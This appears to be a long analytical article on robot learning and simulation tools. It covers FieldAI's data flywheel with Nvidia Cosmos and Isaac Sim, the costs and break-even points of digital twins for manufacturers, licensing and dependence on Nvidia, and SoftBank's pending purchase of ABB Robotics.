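The robot also has to work out where it is. An arm is bolted to the floor, so its controller can calculate the tool's position from the joint angles. A walking robot has no fixed base, and GPS is unreliable indoors and useless underground. The robot can estimate its movement by comparing successive sensor readings, but small errors add up. An error of 1 per cent over a 300 m walk leaves its estimated position 3 m off, which is more than the width of most doorways. It can correct the error when it recognises a place it passed earlier, but it may not recognise the place if someone has built a wall there since.

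Boston Dynamics says that FieldAI's software needs no existing map, GPS, fixed path or cloud connection. In a technical post, FieldAI (2026) says that the robot slows down or takes a more cautious path when it meets something unfamiliar, and acknowledges that this takes longer. If a robot normally walks at 1 m/s and slows to 0.3 m/s for a tenth of its route, the route takes 23 per cent longer. Stopping isn't always safe, because a four-legged robot that stops halfway up a staircase still has to keep its balance, and it blocks the stairs.

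### From a site recording to a new software version

The industry calls learning from robots in use the data flywheel. Robots at work supply data, the developer uses it to improve the model, and the improved model goes back to the robots. When Nvidia introduced Cosmos in January 2025, it applied the term to self-driving cars, saying Cosmos could help turn thousands of human-driven miles into billions of virtual ones. In March 2026, FieldAI (2026) claimed to have the industry's "most extensive" real-world flywheel on industrial sites, but gave no figures for its own fleet or anyone else's.

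Suppose a robot walks down a corridor where workers have hung a sheet of clear plastic to keep out dust. Its cameras show the corridor beyond, and its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, picks up almost nothing from the sheet. The robot walks into it. A full cycle would then run as follows:

1. **The robot records the event.** FieldAI has described this step itself. Its robots collect camera, depth and lidar data during normal missions, so nobody has to make a separate scan.
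2. **Software or a person picks out the few seconds that matter.** FieldAI's account of its data pipeline doesn't include this step. Nvidia has described it only in general terms, with Docca writing that researchers can use failures to guide further learning.
3. **Cosmos generates variations of the event.** Nvidia said in March that FieldAI uses Cosmos to generate data. FieldAI said it was "adopting" a set of Nvidia tools that includes Cosmos, which suggests that the work was at an earlier stage.
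4. **FieldAI retrains the model and tests it.** It has described this step in most detail. It trains policies in Isaac Lab, also using real data, and tests the software in Isaac Sim.
5. **The new version goes to the fleet.** In 2024 FieldAI said that it feeds lessons from work sites into later versions, but it didn't say how often it releases one.

FieldAI also reconstructs the site in 3D with Nvidia's NuRec software before the simulation tests. This kind of neural reconstruction adjusts a 3D model until its rendered views match the recorded images, and can then render the scene from other positions. Engineers can load the model into Isaac Sim and test a new software version in the same corridor many times.

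In a cell built from CAD files, the tray and the clips are separate objects from the start, whereas in a standard reconstruction of a corridor everything is "baked together", according to FieldAI's technical post, so a valve on a pipe can't turn. Engineers have to identify and separate the objects before a robot can practise handling them. The standard reconstruction may be enough for a robot that only has to walk past the valve.

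Sensor errors also carry over into the reconstruction. Voxel51's *Unlock High-Fidelity Simulations and Reconstructions for Robotics and AV* warns that models trained on bad reconstructions can misjudge distances. Voxel51 sells tools for checking such data, but the concern is reasonable. If the camera and lidar clocks differ by 10 milliseconds while the robot turns at 60 degrees a second, their measurements are misaligned by 0.6 degrees, or about 10 cm for an object 10 m away.

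The plastic sheet is hard to reconstruct because the sensors that missed it also supply the data for the reconstruction. If the sheet is missing from the simulated corridor, the new version will pass the test without detecting it. FieldAI lists reflective surfaces and thin obstacles among the conditions it wants to train for, and both are hard to reconstruct for the same reason. Somebody has to check that the object that caused the failure is in the scene.

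### Nvidia's data factory and Microsoft's cloud

Nvidia published the Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint in March 2026 to automate much of the data work. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it is an open reference architecture (a published design for connecting software tools) for generating, augmenting and evaluating training data. The Decoder says it is meant to supply the huge amounts of data that robot models need, including rare cases that are expensive to record.

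NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate the scenes. According to NVIDIA, Transfer 2.5 can change the weather, lighting and terrain of a simulated scene in several camera views at once, and Predict 2.5 can create a new multi-camera video from one image, a video or a written prompt. Cosmos 3, the version announced in March, both generates scenes and reasons about them. NVIDIA later explained that one part of the model analyses the scene's contents and passes instructions to the part that generates the images.

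A developer could therefore turn one recording of the plastic sheet into versions at dusk, with a wet floor or with dust on the plastic. The evaluation stage matters because a generator can introduce mistakes. If it erases the sheet but the label still marks an obstacle, the model learns to stop in front of empty space. Fog or dust would also change the lidar readings, which have to match the camera images. FieldAI doesn't explain how it handles this.

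In March Nvidia said that Microsoft was integrating the blueprint into Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, for developers including FieldAI and Teradyne Robotics, which owns Universal Robots. This should let FieldAI rent, rather than buy, the computing power to generate a large batch of data. Another Nvidia tool, OSMO, coordinates the work across many computers. FieldAI already uses it to automate the stages from importing site data to checking the finished reconstruction.

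Rev Lebaredian, Nvidia's vice president for simulation technology, summed up the idea as "compute is data" and said the blueprint shortens training "from years to months", according to The Robot Report. He named no project that had saved this much time. FieldAI does not appear to have published results from the blueprint since March. In November, The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) listed FieldAI among Nvidia's partners, but the listing doesn't show which of the new tools it uses. Nvidia also has a financial interest in FieldAI's success, because its venture capital arm contributed to the $405 million that FieldAI (2025) announced it had raised.

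### Deployments and measured results

FieldAI's software is in commercial use, but the published figures give more detail about the business than about the robots. In *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the company had more than 30 customers, including construction firms, data centre operators and defence companies. Its revenue and customer contracts together had passed $135 million, a total that includes money promised but not yet earned.

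In 2024 FieldAI claimed deployment at "hundreds of sites". This doesn't conflict with the later number of customers, because one customer can have many sites and a site may count after a short trial. By August 2025, robots with its software were working daily in Japan, Europe and the United States, according to PYMNTS's *FieldAI Raises $405 Million for Robotic AI and General-Purpose Robots*.

Two large companies have since announced work with FieldAI. Caterpillar, which makes construction and mining equipment, is exploring inspections, digital twins, earlier risk warnings and better planning. Calloway (2026), in *Caterpillar and FieldAI Advance AI-Powered Jobsite Tech*, calls these early applications and notes that the companies did not disclose the sites or how much money is involved. The Japanese builder Kajima appears to be further along. FieldAI's *Field-Deployed General Robot Intelligence*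 lists a November announcement of a "full-scale deployment" on Kajima's construction sites, though that could mean ten robots or several hundred.

In FieldAI's March announcement, an unnamed executive at a manufacturing company said that a job that once took three and a half months now takes 12 hours. FieldAI describes this as more than 200 times faster, which is right only if the three and a half months include nights and weekends. Counting only working hours, about 600, the job is 50 times faster, which would still be a large improvement. The job was apparently making a digital twin, so the figure doesn't show that the robots have become better at their work.

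FieldAI does not appear to have published its fleet size, total robot-hours or failure rate. The most useful evidence that deployments improve its software would be how often people had to step in per 1,000 robot-hours, for each software version at similar sites. A fleet that moves from tidy data centres to mines may need more help even if its software has improved. FieldAI could also report how much of the time its robots slow down because of something unfamiliar. It says that training in reconstructed sites helps measure this, but gives no result.

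### When the cycle slows down

A flywheel depends on events the model can still learn from, and these become rarer as the model improves. Suppose a robot encounters something new to the model once in 10,000 robot-hours. A fleet of 100 robots working 10 hours a day completes 1,000 robot-hours daily, so it encounters one such event about every ten days. If the next improvement depends on events that occur once in 100,000 robot-hours, the same fleet encounters one about every 100 days. A fleet of 100 is a realistic size, since ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, has deployed more than 200, according to Sacra.

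The new events will also differ from each other. Suppose there are 500 kinds of rare event, and each occurs once in a million robot-hours. The fleet would meet one of them every two days, but would take 1,000 days on average to meet any particular kind. This is the best argument for Cosmos, because a developer with one recording of the plastic sheet can't wait three years for the next. However, the variations all start from the same sheet in the same corridor, so they may not cover a sheet that flaps in the wind.

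Faster computers don't shorten the wait for new training data. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), an earlier Nvidia simulator, Isaac Gym, had already cut training times from days to hours. A developer could then retrain the model overnight but still have to wait another week for new data.

The robots record a great deal of repetitive material. A new event lasting one minute would be one of the 600,000 minutes that the fleet records in ten days. Sending everything to a data centre is impractical on many sites. A robot that records 50 megabits a second produces 225 gigabytes in a ten-hour day, which takes five hours to upload at 100 megabits a second. The robot therefore needs to mark the interesting moments itself. It can save the recording whenever the model's confidence drops and the robot slows down, but this misses cases like the plastic sheet, where confidence stayed high until the robot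 hit it. Falls, emergency stops and human takeovers are better signals for such cases.

People then have to label at least some of what the robots have marked. If the software marks one minute in a thousand, the fleet produces an hour of marked recordings a day. If each recorded minute takes an hour to label, this would be full-time work for seven or eight people. The labellers also need a common rule for doubtful cases, such as whether a plastic sheet is a barrier or a curtain that the robot may push aside.

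Site owners may refuse to let recordings leave the site, because the footage can show unfinished designs, security arrangements and the faces of workers from many subcontractors. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics uses customers' data to improve its own inspection software for Spot but doesn't share it with anyone else. FieldAI didn't say in its March announcements who may keep or reuse its recordings. Its defence customers are among the most likely to refuse to share them, and their sites may differ most from the rest of the training data.

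Sacra reports that FieldAI uses federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model locally and sends back only the changes. This would ease the problem, but FieldAI's March announcements don't mention federated learning. They describe a growing library of reconstructed sites, which suggests that detailed data does leave the site. A customer should settle in the contract which recordings FieldAI may take, whether it may use them for other customers, and what happens when the contract ends. Deleting a recording doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

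An update can also damage skills the robot already had. After training on hundreds of plastic sheets, the robot might hesitate at every glass door. FieldAI's main protection is regression testing, which repeats old tests on each new version. In 2024 the company said it used thousands of standard simulated environments and tested every version for hundreds of hours before release. It also noted that two policies can behave alike in most scenes and differ only in unusual ones.

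If the old version passes 1,960 of 2,000 scenes and the new one passes 1,970, the new one may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15 new ones. Engineers need to look at those 15 before release, especially if they all involve stairs. They also have to add rare events to the tests deliberately, because 500 hours of ordinary simulated work has only about a 5 per cent chance of including an event that occurs once in 10,000 hours.

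Releasing an update to a few robots at first limits the harm from faults the tests miss. But five robots working 10 hours a day run for a total of only 700 hours in two weeks, which gives them about an even chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours.

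## Deciding whether to adopt these tools

FieldAI can spread the cost of better simulation over every robot that runs its software, but a manufacturer with one robot cell has to recover the cost from that cell. The manufacturer's decision therefore depends mostly on how often the cell will change and what usually goes wrong when it does.

### Which jobs gain most

A company can start with the log of the last cell it set up. In an invented example, commissioning took 20 days, with eight spent on fixtures, wiring and late deliveries, five on robot positions and timing, four on the camera, and three on parts that slipped or jammed. Ordinary offline programming can already shorten the five days spent on positions and timing. Realistic rendering helps only with the camera and contact physics only with the slipping or jamming parts, so a perfect simulation of both would have saved at most seven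 days, or 35 per cent. Many companies could work out their own figures from timesheets in an afternoon.

Camera-guided cells that often handle new product variants stand to gain most, because the lamps, the camera and the arm stay in the virtual cell and the engineer only has to add the new part. A line that is expensive to stop is also a good candidate, since engineers can test a change on a PC while production continues.

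These tools add very little for an arm that welds the same clamped bracket for five years, because ordinary offline programming is enough. Frequent changes don't always justify a detailed digital twin either. If a small workshop switches products every week but an operator can teach the new positions by hand in an hour, a twin that takes two days to update slows the work down.

### Four ways to simulate a cell

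For a cell with one make of robot and no camera, the maker's ordinary offline programming software is the sensible default. It runs on a cheap PC, and the programmers probably know it already.

A robot maker's Nvidia-based tool is worth considering when the cell depends on a camera and the arm's exact motion also matters. For now, the main option is FANUC's link between ROBOGUIDE and Isaac Sim, since ABB's HyperReality does not appear to be on general sale.

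Using Isaac Sim directly suits a company that wants to train its own models or compare arms from several makers in one scene. The company needs someone who can write software, and the simulated arm's timing will be approximate unless that person also connects the maker's virtual controller.

A simulator that works across brands is usually better for a whole line, where robots from different makers share conveyors and signals. Visual Components' program has a library of more than 4,000 ready-made components, including robots, conveyors and forklifts, according to AZoRobotics. Its FactoryLens viewport would help a manager picture the factory, but the company still describes synthetic data and model training as future uses. Visual Components belongs to KUKA, which may matter to buyers of other robot brands.

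Rockwell Automation is doing something similar with Emulate3D, the simulator it used to train its box-detection model. In November, Automation World's *Rockwell Automation Integrates NVIDIA Omniverse Into Emulate3D* (2026) reported that Rockwell was adding Nvidia's technology so that manufacturers can test entire factories before building them. Rockwell mainly sells factory control systems, so Emulate3D is a natural candidate when the hard part of a project is coordinating the machines.

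Several alternatives work without Nvidia hardware. RoboDK can program arms from many makers on an ordinary PC. Gazebo, an open-source tool popular with ROS developers, simulates arms, cameras and lidar. MuJoCo, an open-source physics engine from Google DeepMind, simulates contact between objects on ordinary processors. For the clip cell, an engineer could render training images in Blender, which also supports AMD and Intel graphics cards, and program the arm in RobotStudio.

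That combination would cost little in licences, but the engineer would have to write scripts to scatter the clips and save their positions as labels. It would also miss faults that involve lighting and motion together, such as the arm's shadow falling on the clips.

### Hardware, licences and staff

The hardware requirements in ABB's release notes for RobotStudio 2026.2 are much lower than those in Nvidia's *Isaac Sim Requirements*:

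| | RobotStudio 2026.2 | Isaac Sim, minimum | Isaac Sim, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | Gaming card from any leading vendor | GeForce RTX 4080 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| Graphics memory | Not specified | 16 GB | 48 GB |
| Main memory | 8 GB, or 16 GB for large CAD models | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Disk space | 10 GB | 50 GB | 1 TB |

ABB advises against paying extra for a workstation card, because RobotStudio doesn't use the card's additional features. The RTX 4080 is also a gaming card, so an engineer with a recent high-end gaming PC may be able to run both RobotStudio and Isaac Sim. But a PC with an AMD card can't run Isaac Sim, even if it runs RobotStudio well.

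Even a powerful AI server may be unsuitable for Isaac Sim, which needs processors with ray-tracing cores. Nvidia's A100 and H100, which many companies rent to train AI models, lack these cores, and Nvidia doesn't support them for Isaac Sim. Simulated scenes with many sensors are especially likely to run out of graphics memory.

The minimum has also risen over the years. An early edition of Nvidia's requirements listed an RTX 2070 and a later one an RTX 3070, both with 8 GB. A company that buys the current minimum could need new graphics cards well before the robot wears out.

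Omniverse has been free for production as well as development since May 2026, according to Nvidia's *Omniverse Licensing*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Quietly Makes Omniverse Free for Production Use* gives the earlier list price as $4,500 per graphics processor per year, so a team with four single-card PCs would save $18,000 a year at that price. Nvidia said when it announced the change that companies without a support subscription have to rely on its developer forum and Discord server.

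The change's effect on integrators, the companies that build robot cells for others, is less clear. Nvidia now says companies may freely redistribute software built with Omniverse, but its *License FAQ* for Isaac Sim still requires a paid licence from anyone who installs the complete simulator on a client's computer as a turnkey system. The FAQ may be out of date. In a forum thread, *Clarification on Charging Customers for Software Built with Omniverse*, a developer of digital twins asked whether "freely redistributed" meant that customers had to get the software for free. The phrase more naturally means that no fee is due to Nvidia, but an integrator should get this in writing.

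The FAQ describes a way around the problem. The manufacturer can install its own copy of Isaac Sim, free for any number of users, and buy the scene files and custom code from the integrator. An integrator can also run the simulation on its own computers and sell only the results.

Licence fees and graphics cards are likely to cost less than the engineers' time. If a cell contains 40 different objects and each takes two hours to weigh, measure and describe, the product models alone take ten working days. The company also needs someone who understands rendering, physics settings and the factory's process. If that person leaves, the twin may fall out of use.

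Upkeep adds to the cost. Nvidia supports each production branch, a version of Omniverse that it keeps stable for business use, for nine months with monthly security patches (Nvidia, *Omniverse Production Branch*, 2026). According to Nvidia's notice, support for the previous branch ended on 31 August 2026. Old versions still work after support ends, but a robot cell used for ten years would span about 13 support periods.

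Add-ins written for versions of ABB's RobotStudio before 2026 won't load until their developers migrate them to Microsoft's newer .NET software, and most users now need an online account to get a licence. A factory that keeps its engineering PCs off the internet should check how activation works for both products. Nvidia lets users download its 3D models for offline use, and ABB still offers licences tied to a single PC, which don't require the account.

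### A break-even example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a digital twin costs €30,000, including product models, training and a share of the PC. Commissioning with the company's current method takes 20 days, and each day costs €4,000 in wages and delayed production. If C is the cost of the twin, D the number of days and c the cost of a day, the twin pays for itself when it saves at least this share of the time:

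s = C / (D × c) = 30,000 / (20 × 4,000) = 37.5 per cent

The table compares this cell with two others. One has six later variants, each needing five days of commissioning at €4,000 a day and €5,000 of extra work on the twin. The other is the original 20-day job on a running line, where each day of stoppage costs €20,000.

| Commissioning time saved | One product | Six later variants | Stopped line |
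|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €34,000 gain | €100,000 gain | €290,000 gain |
| 40% | €2,000 gain | €20,000 gain | €130,000 gain |
| 10% | €22,000 loss | €40,000 loss | €10,000 gain |
| Break-even point | 37.5% | 30% | 7.5% |

The 80 per cent row matches the maximum saving that ABB promises for HyperReality. In the log at the start of this section, even a perfect simulation of the camera and the contacts would save only 35 per cent, so the twin for the single-product cell would still lose €2,000.

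New variants improve the return on a digital twin only if the twin saves more on each one than the update costs. Five days of commissioning cost €20,000, so a €5,000 update pays off if it saves more than a quarter of that time. If it saves only 10 per cent, each new variant adds €3,000 to the loss. A manufacturer should therefore estimate the cost of an update separately from the cost of the first model.

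The stopped line looks like an easy decision only if the work would have stopped production. If the company does the work during its summer shutdown, finishing three days early may be worth almost nothing.

The result is also sensitive to the cost of the twin. If the single-product model costs €45,000 instead of €30,000, as could easily happen on a first attempt, the break-even point rises to about 56 per cent. For most companies, the sensible first project is therefore a cell that will soon need several variants, even if another cell would make a more impressive demonstration.

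### How much a buyer would depend on Nvidia

Open formats and open code are reasons to worry less about depending on Nvidia. An engineer can describe the tray, lamps and clips in OpenUSD, then try a FANUC arm and a KUKA arm in the same scene. Isaac Sim's own code and the Newton engine are open source, and Nvidia has also opened the code that connects PhysX to the simulator, according to Nvidia's *Physics Power Unlocked*.

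Shared tools help with hiring too, because an engineer who has learned Isaac Sim with one make of robot can use most of that knowledge with another. StorageReview called the end of the subscription "great news for the community" and ranked it among Nvidia's larger licensing changes.

However, Isaac Sim's open code doesn't run without Omniverse Kit, a proprietary framework. The June 2025 licence for Kit and other additional components permits their use only on systems with Nvidia graphics processors. Nvidia can end the agreement with 30 days' notice and may change or discontinue any part of the software. It limits its total liability to five US dollars. Users must also cover Nvidia's costs from any claim over a product they developed with the software.

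Terms like these are common for free software from large companies, and Nvidia has little reason to drive away its users. But a manufacturer that plans to rely on the simulator for ten years has no promise that it will stay available or free. Nvidia announced the end of the subscription in a forum post and could bring back a fee for later versions just as quietly. According to StorageReview, the old prices angered some developers, one of whom started a forum thread about a $25,000 charge for Nucleus, Nvidia's server for sharing scenes. The licence predates the May 2026 change, so a buyer should read the current text before relying on these terms.

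A company might also depend on Nvidia at several steps, rendering its scenes on an Nvidia card, training its model on Nvidia processors and running that model on a Jetson in the cell. Newton's code is open, but it is built on Nvidia's Warp programming framework and needs an Nvidia processor to run at full speed.

Switching robot makers wouldn't necessarily help, because FANUC, ABB, Yaskawa and KUKA are all working with Nvidia. If several of them use the same physics engine, their simulations may share its errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

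Most manufacturers can tolerate the risk of relying on Nvidia for simulation alone. If Nvidia withdrew the software, engineers would lose a planning tool, but the robots would keep running their existing programs. Running a learned model on a Jetson is a more serious commitment, because production depends on the model and a failed module needs a compatible replacement. A company can keep spare modules and ask its supplier how long replacements will stay on sale.

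The company can also make it easier to switch to other software later by keeping the original CAD files, material measurements, labelled images and recorded demonstrations in common formats outside Nvidia's software. Even in an OpenUSD file, settings specific to PhysX may not work in another simulator. A model that Nvidia's tools have optimised for one type of processor may not run on another, so the company needs to keep the original version as well.

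The best test is to move one finished cell to a program that doesn't use Nvidia's software and record how long it takes to get the cell working there. If one cell takes 15 hours, 20 similar cells would take about 300. That would be a nuisance, but a company could plan for it.

### SoftBank's purchase of ABB Robotics

Anyone choosing ABB's tools also has to consider a planned change of owner. In October 2025 ABB agreed to sell its robotics business to the Japanese investment group SoftBank for $5.375 billion. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025) gave mid-to-late 2026 as the planned closing date, subject to approval in the European Union, China and the United States.

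The sale does not appear to have closed by early December 2026. Financing was in place by August, when the law firm Linklaters (2026) reported its work on a $1.75 billion loan for the purchase. But on 5 November, Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026) reported that the sale had stalled because Chinese authorities, concerned that data could leave the country, had barred SoftBank from taking over the Chinese part of the business.

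SoftBank had planned to buy all the shares of a new company containing ABB's whole robotics business. It could try to satisfy the authorities, buy the business without its Chinese part, or give up the purchase. If the Chinese part ends up with a different owner, a manufacturer with factories in both China and Europe might have to deal with two suppliers. The manufacturer would need to know whether both suppliers would offer the same RobotStudio versions, and whether it could still move virtual cells and production data between its factories.

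A completed sale to SoftBank could speed up ABB's AI work. SoftBank says it wants to revive the division's growth by investing in AI, after revenue fell by about 7 per cent in 2024 to $2.28 billion. SoftBank also owns a stake in Skild AI, whose robot model ABB is already adopting. That could lead to closer technical links between ABB and Skild, but also give ABB less reason to support competing models. A customer who prefers another model should ask whether ABB will keep its interfaces open to outside software.

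The loan might raise prices for software and support, because the owner would have a reason to charge more if the robotics business had to pay the interest itself. At an assumed rate of 7 per cent, the interest would be about $120 million a year, compared with the division's operating profit of $277 million in 2024. Linklaters doesn't say who the borrower is, so the robotics business may not have to pay the interest.

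ABB's robots will keep working whoever owns the company, so the change of ownership is no reason to avoid them. But customers have reason to settle some contract terms before it happens, especially how long ABB will support the software, how much the licence fee can rise, and whether they can keep using an old version if a new owner discontinues the product.
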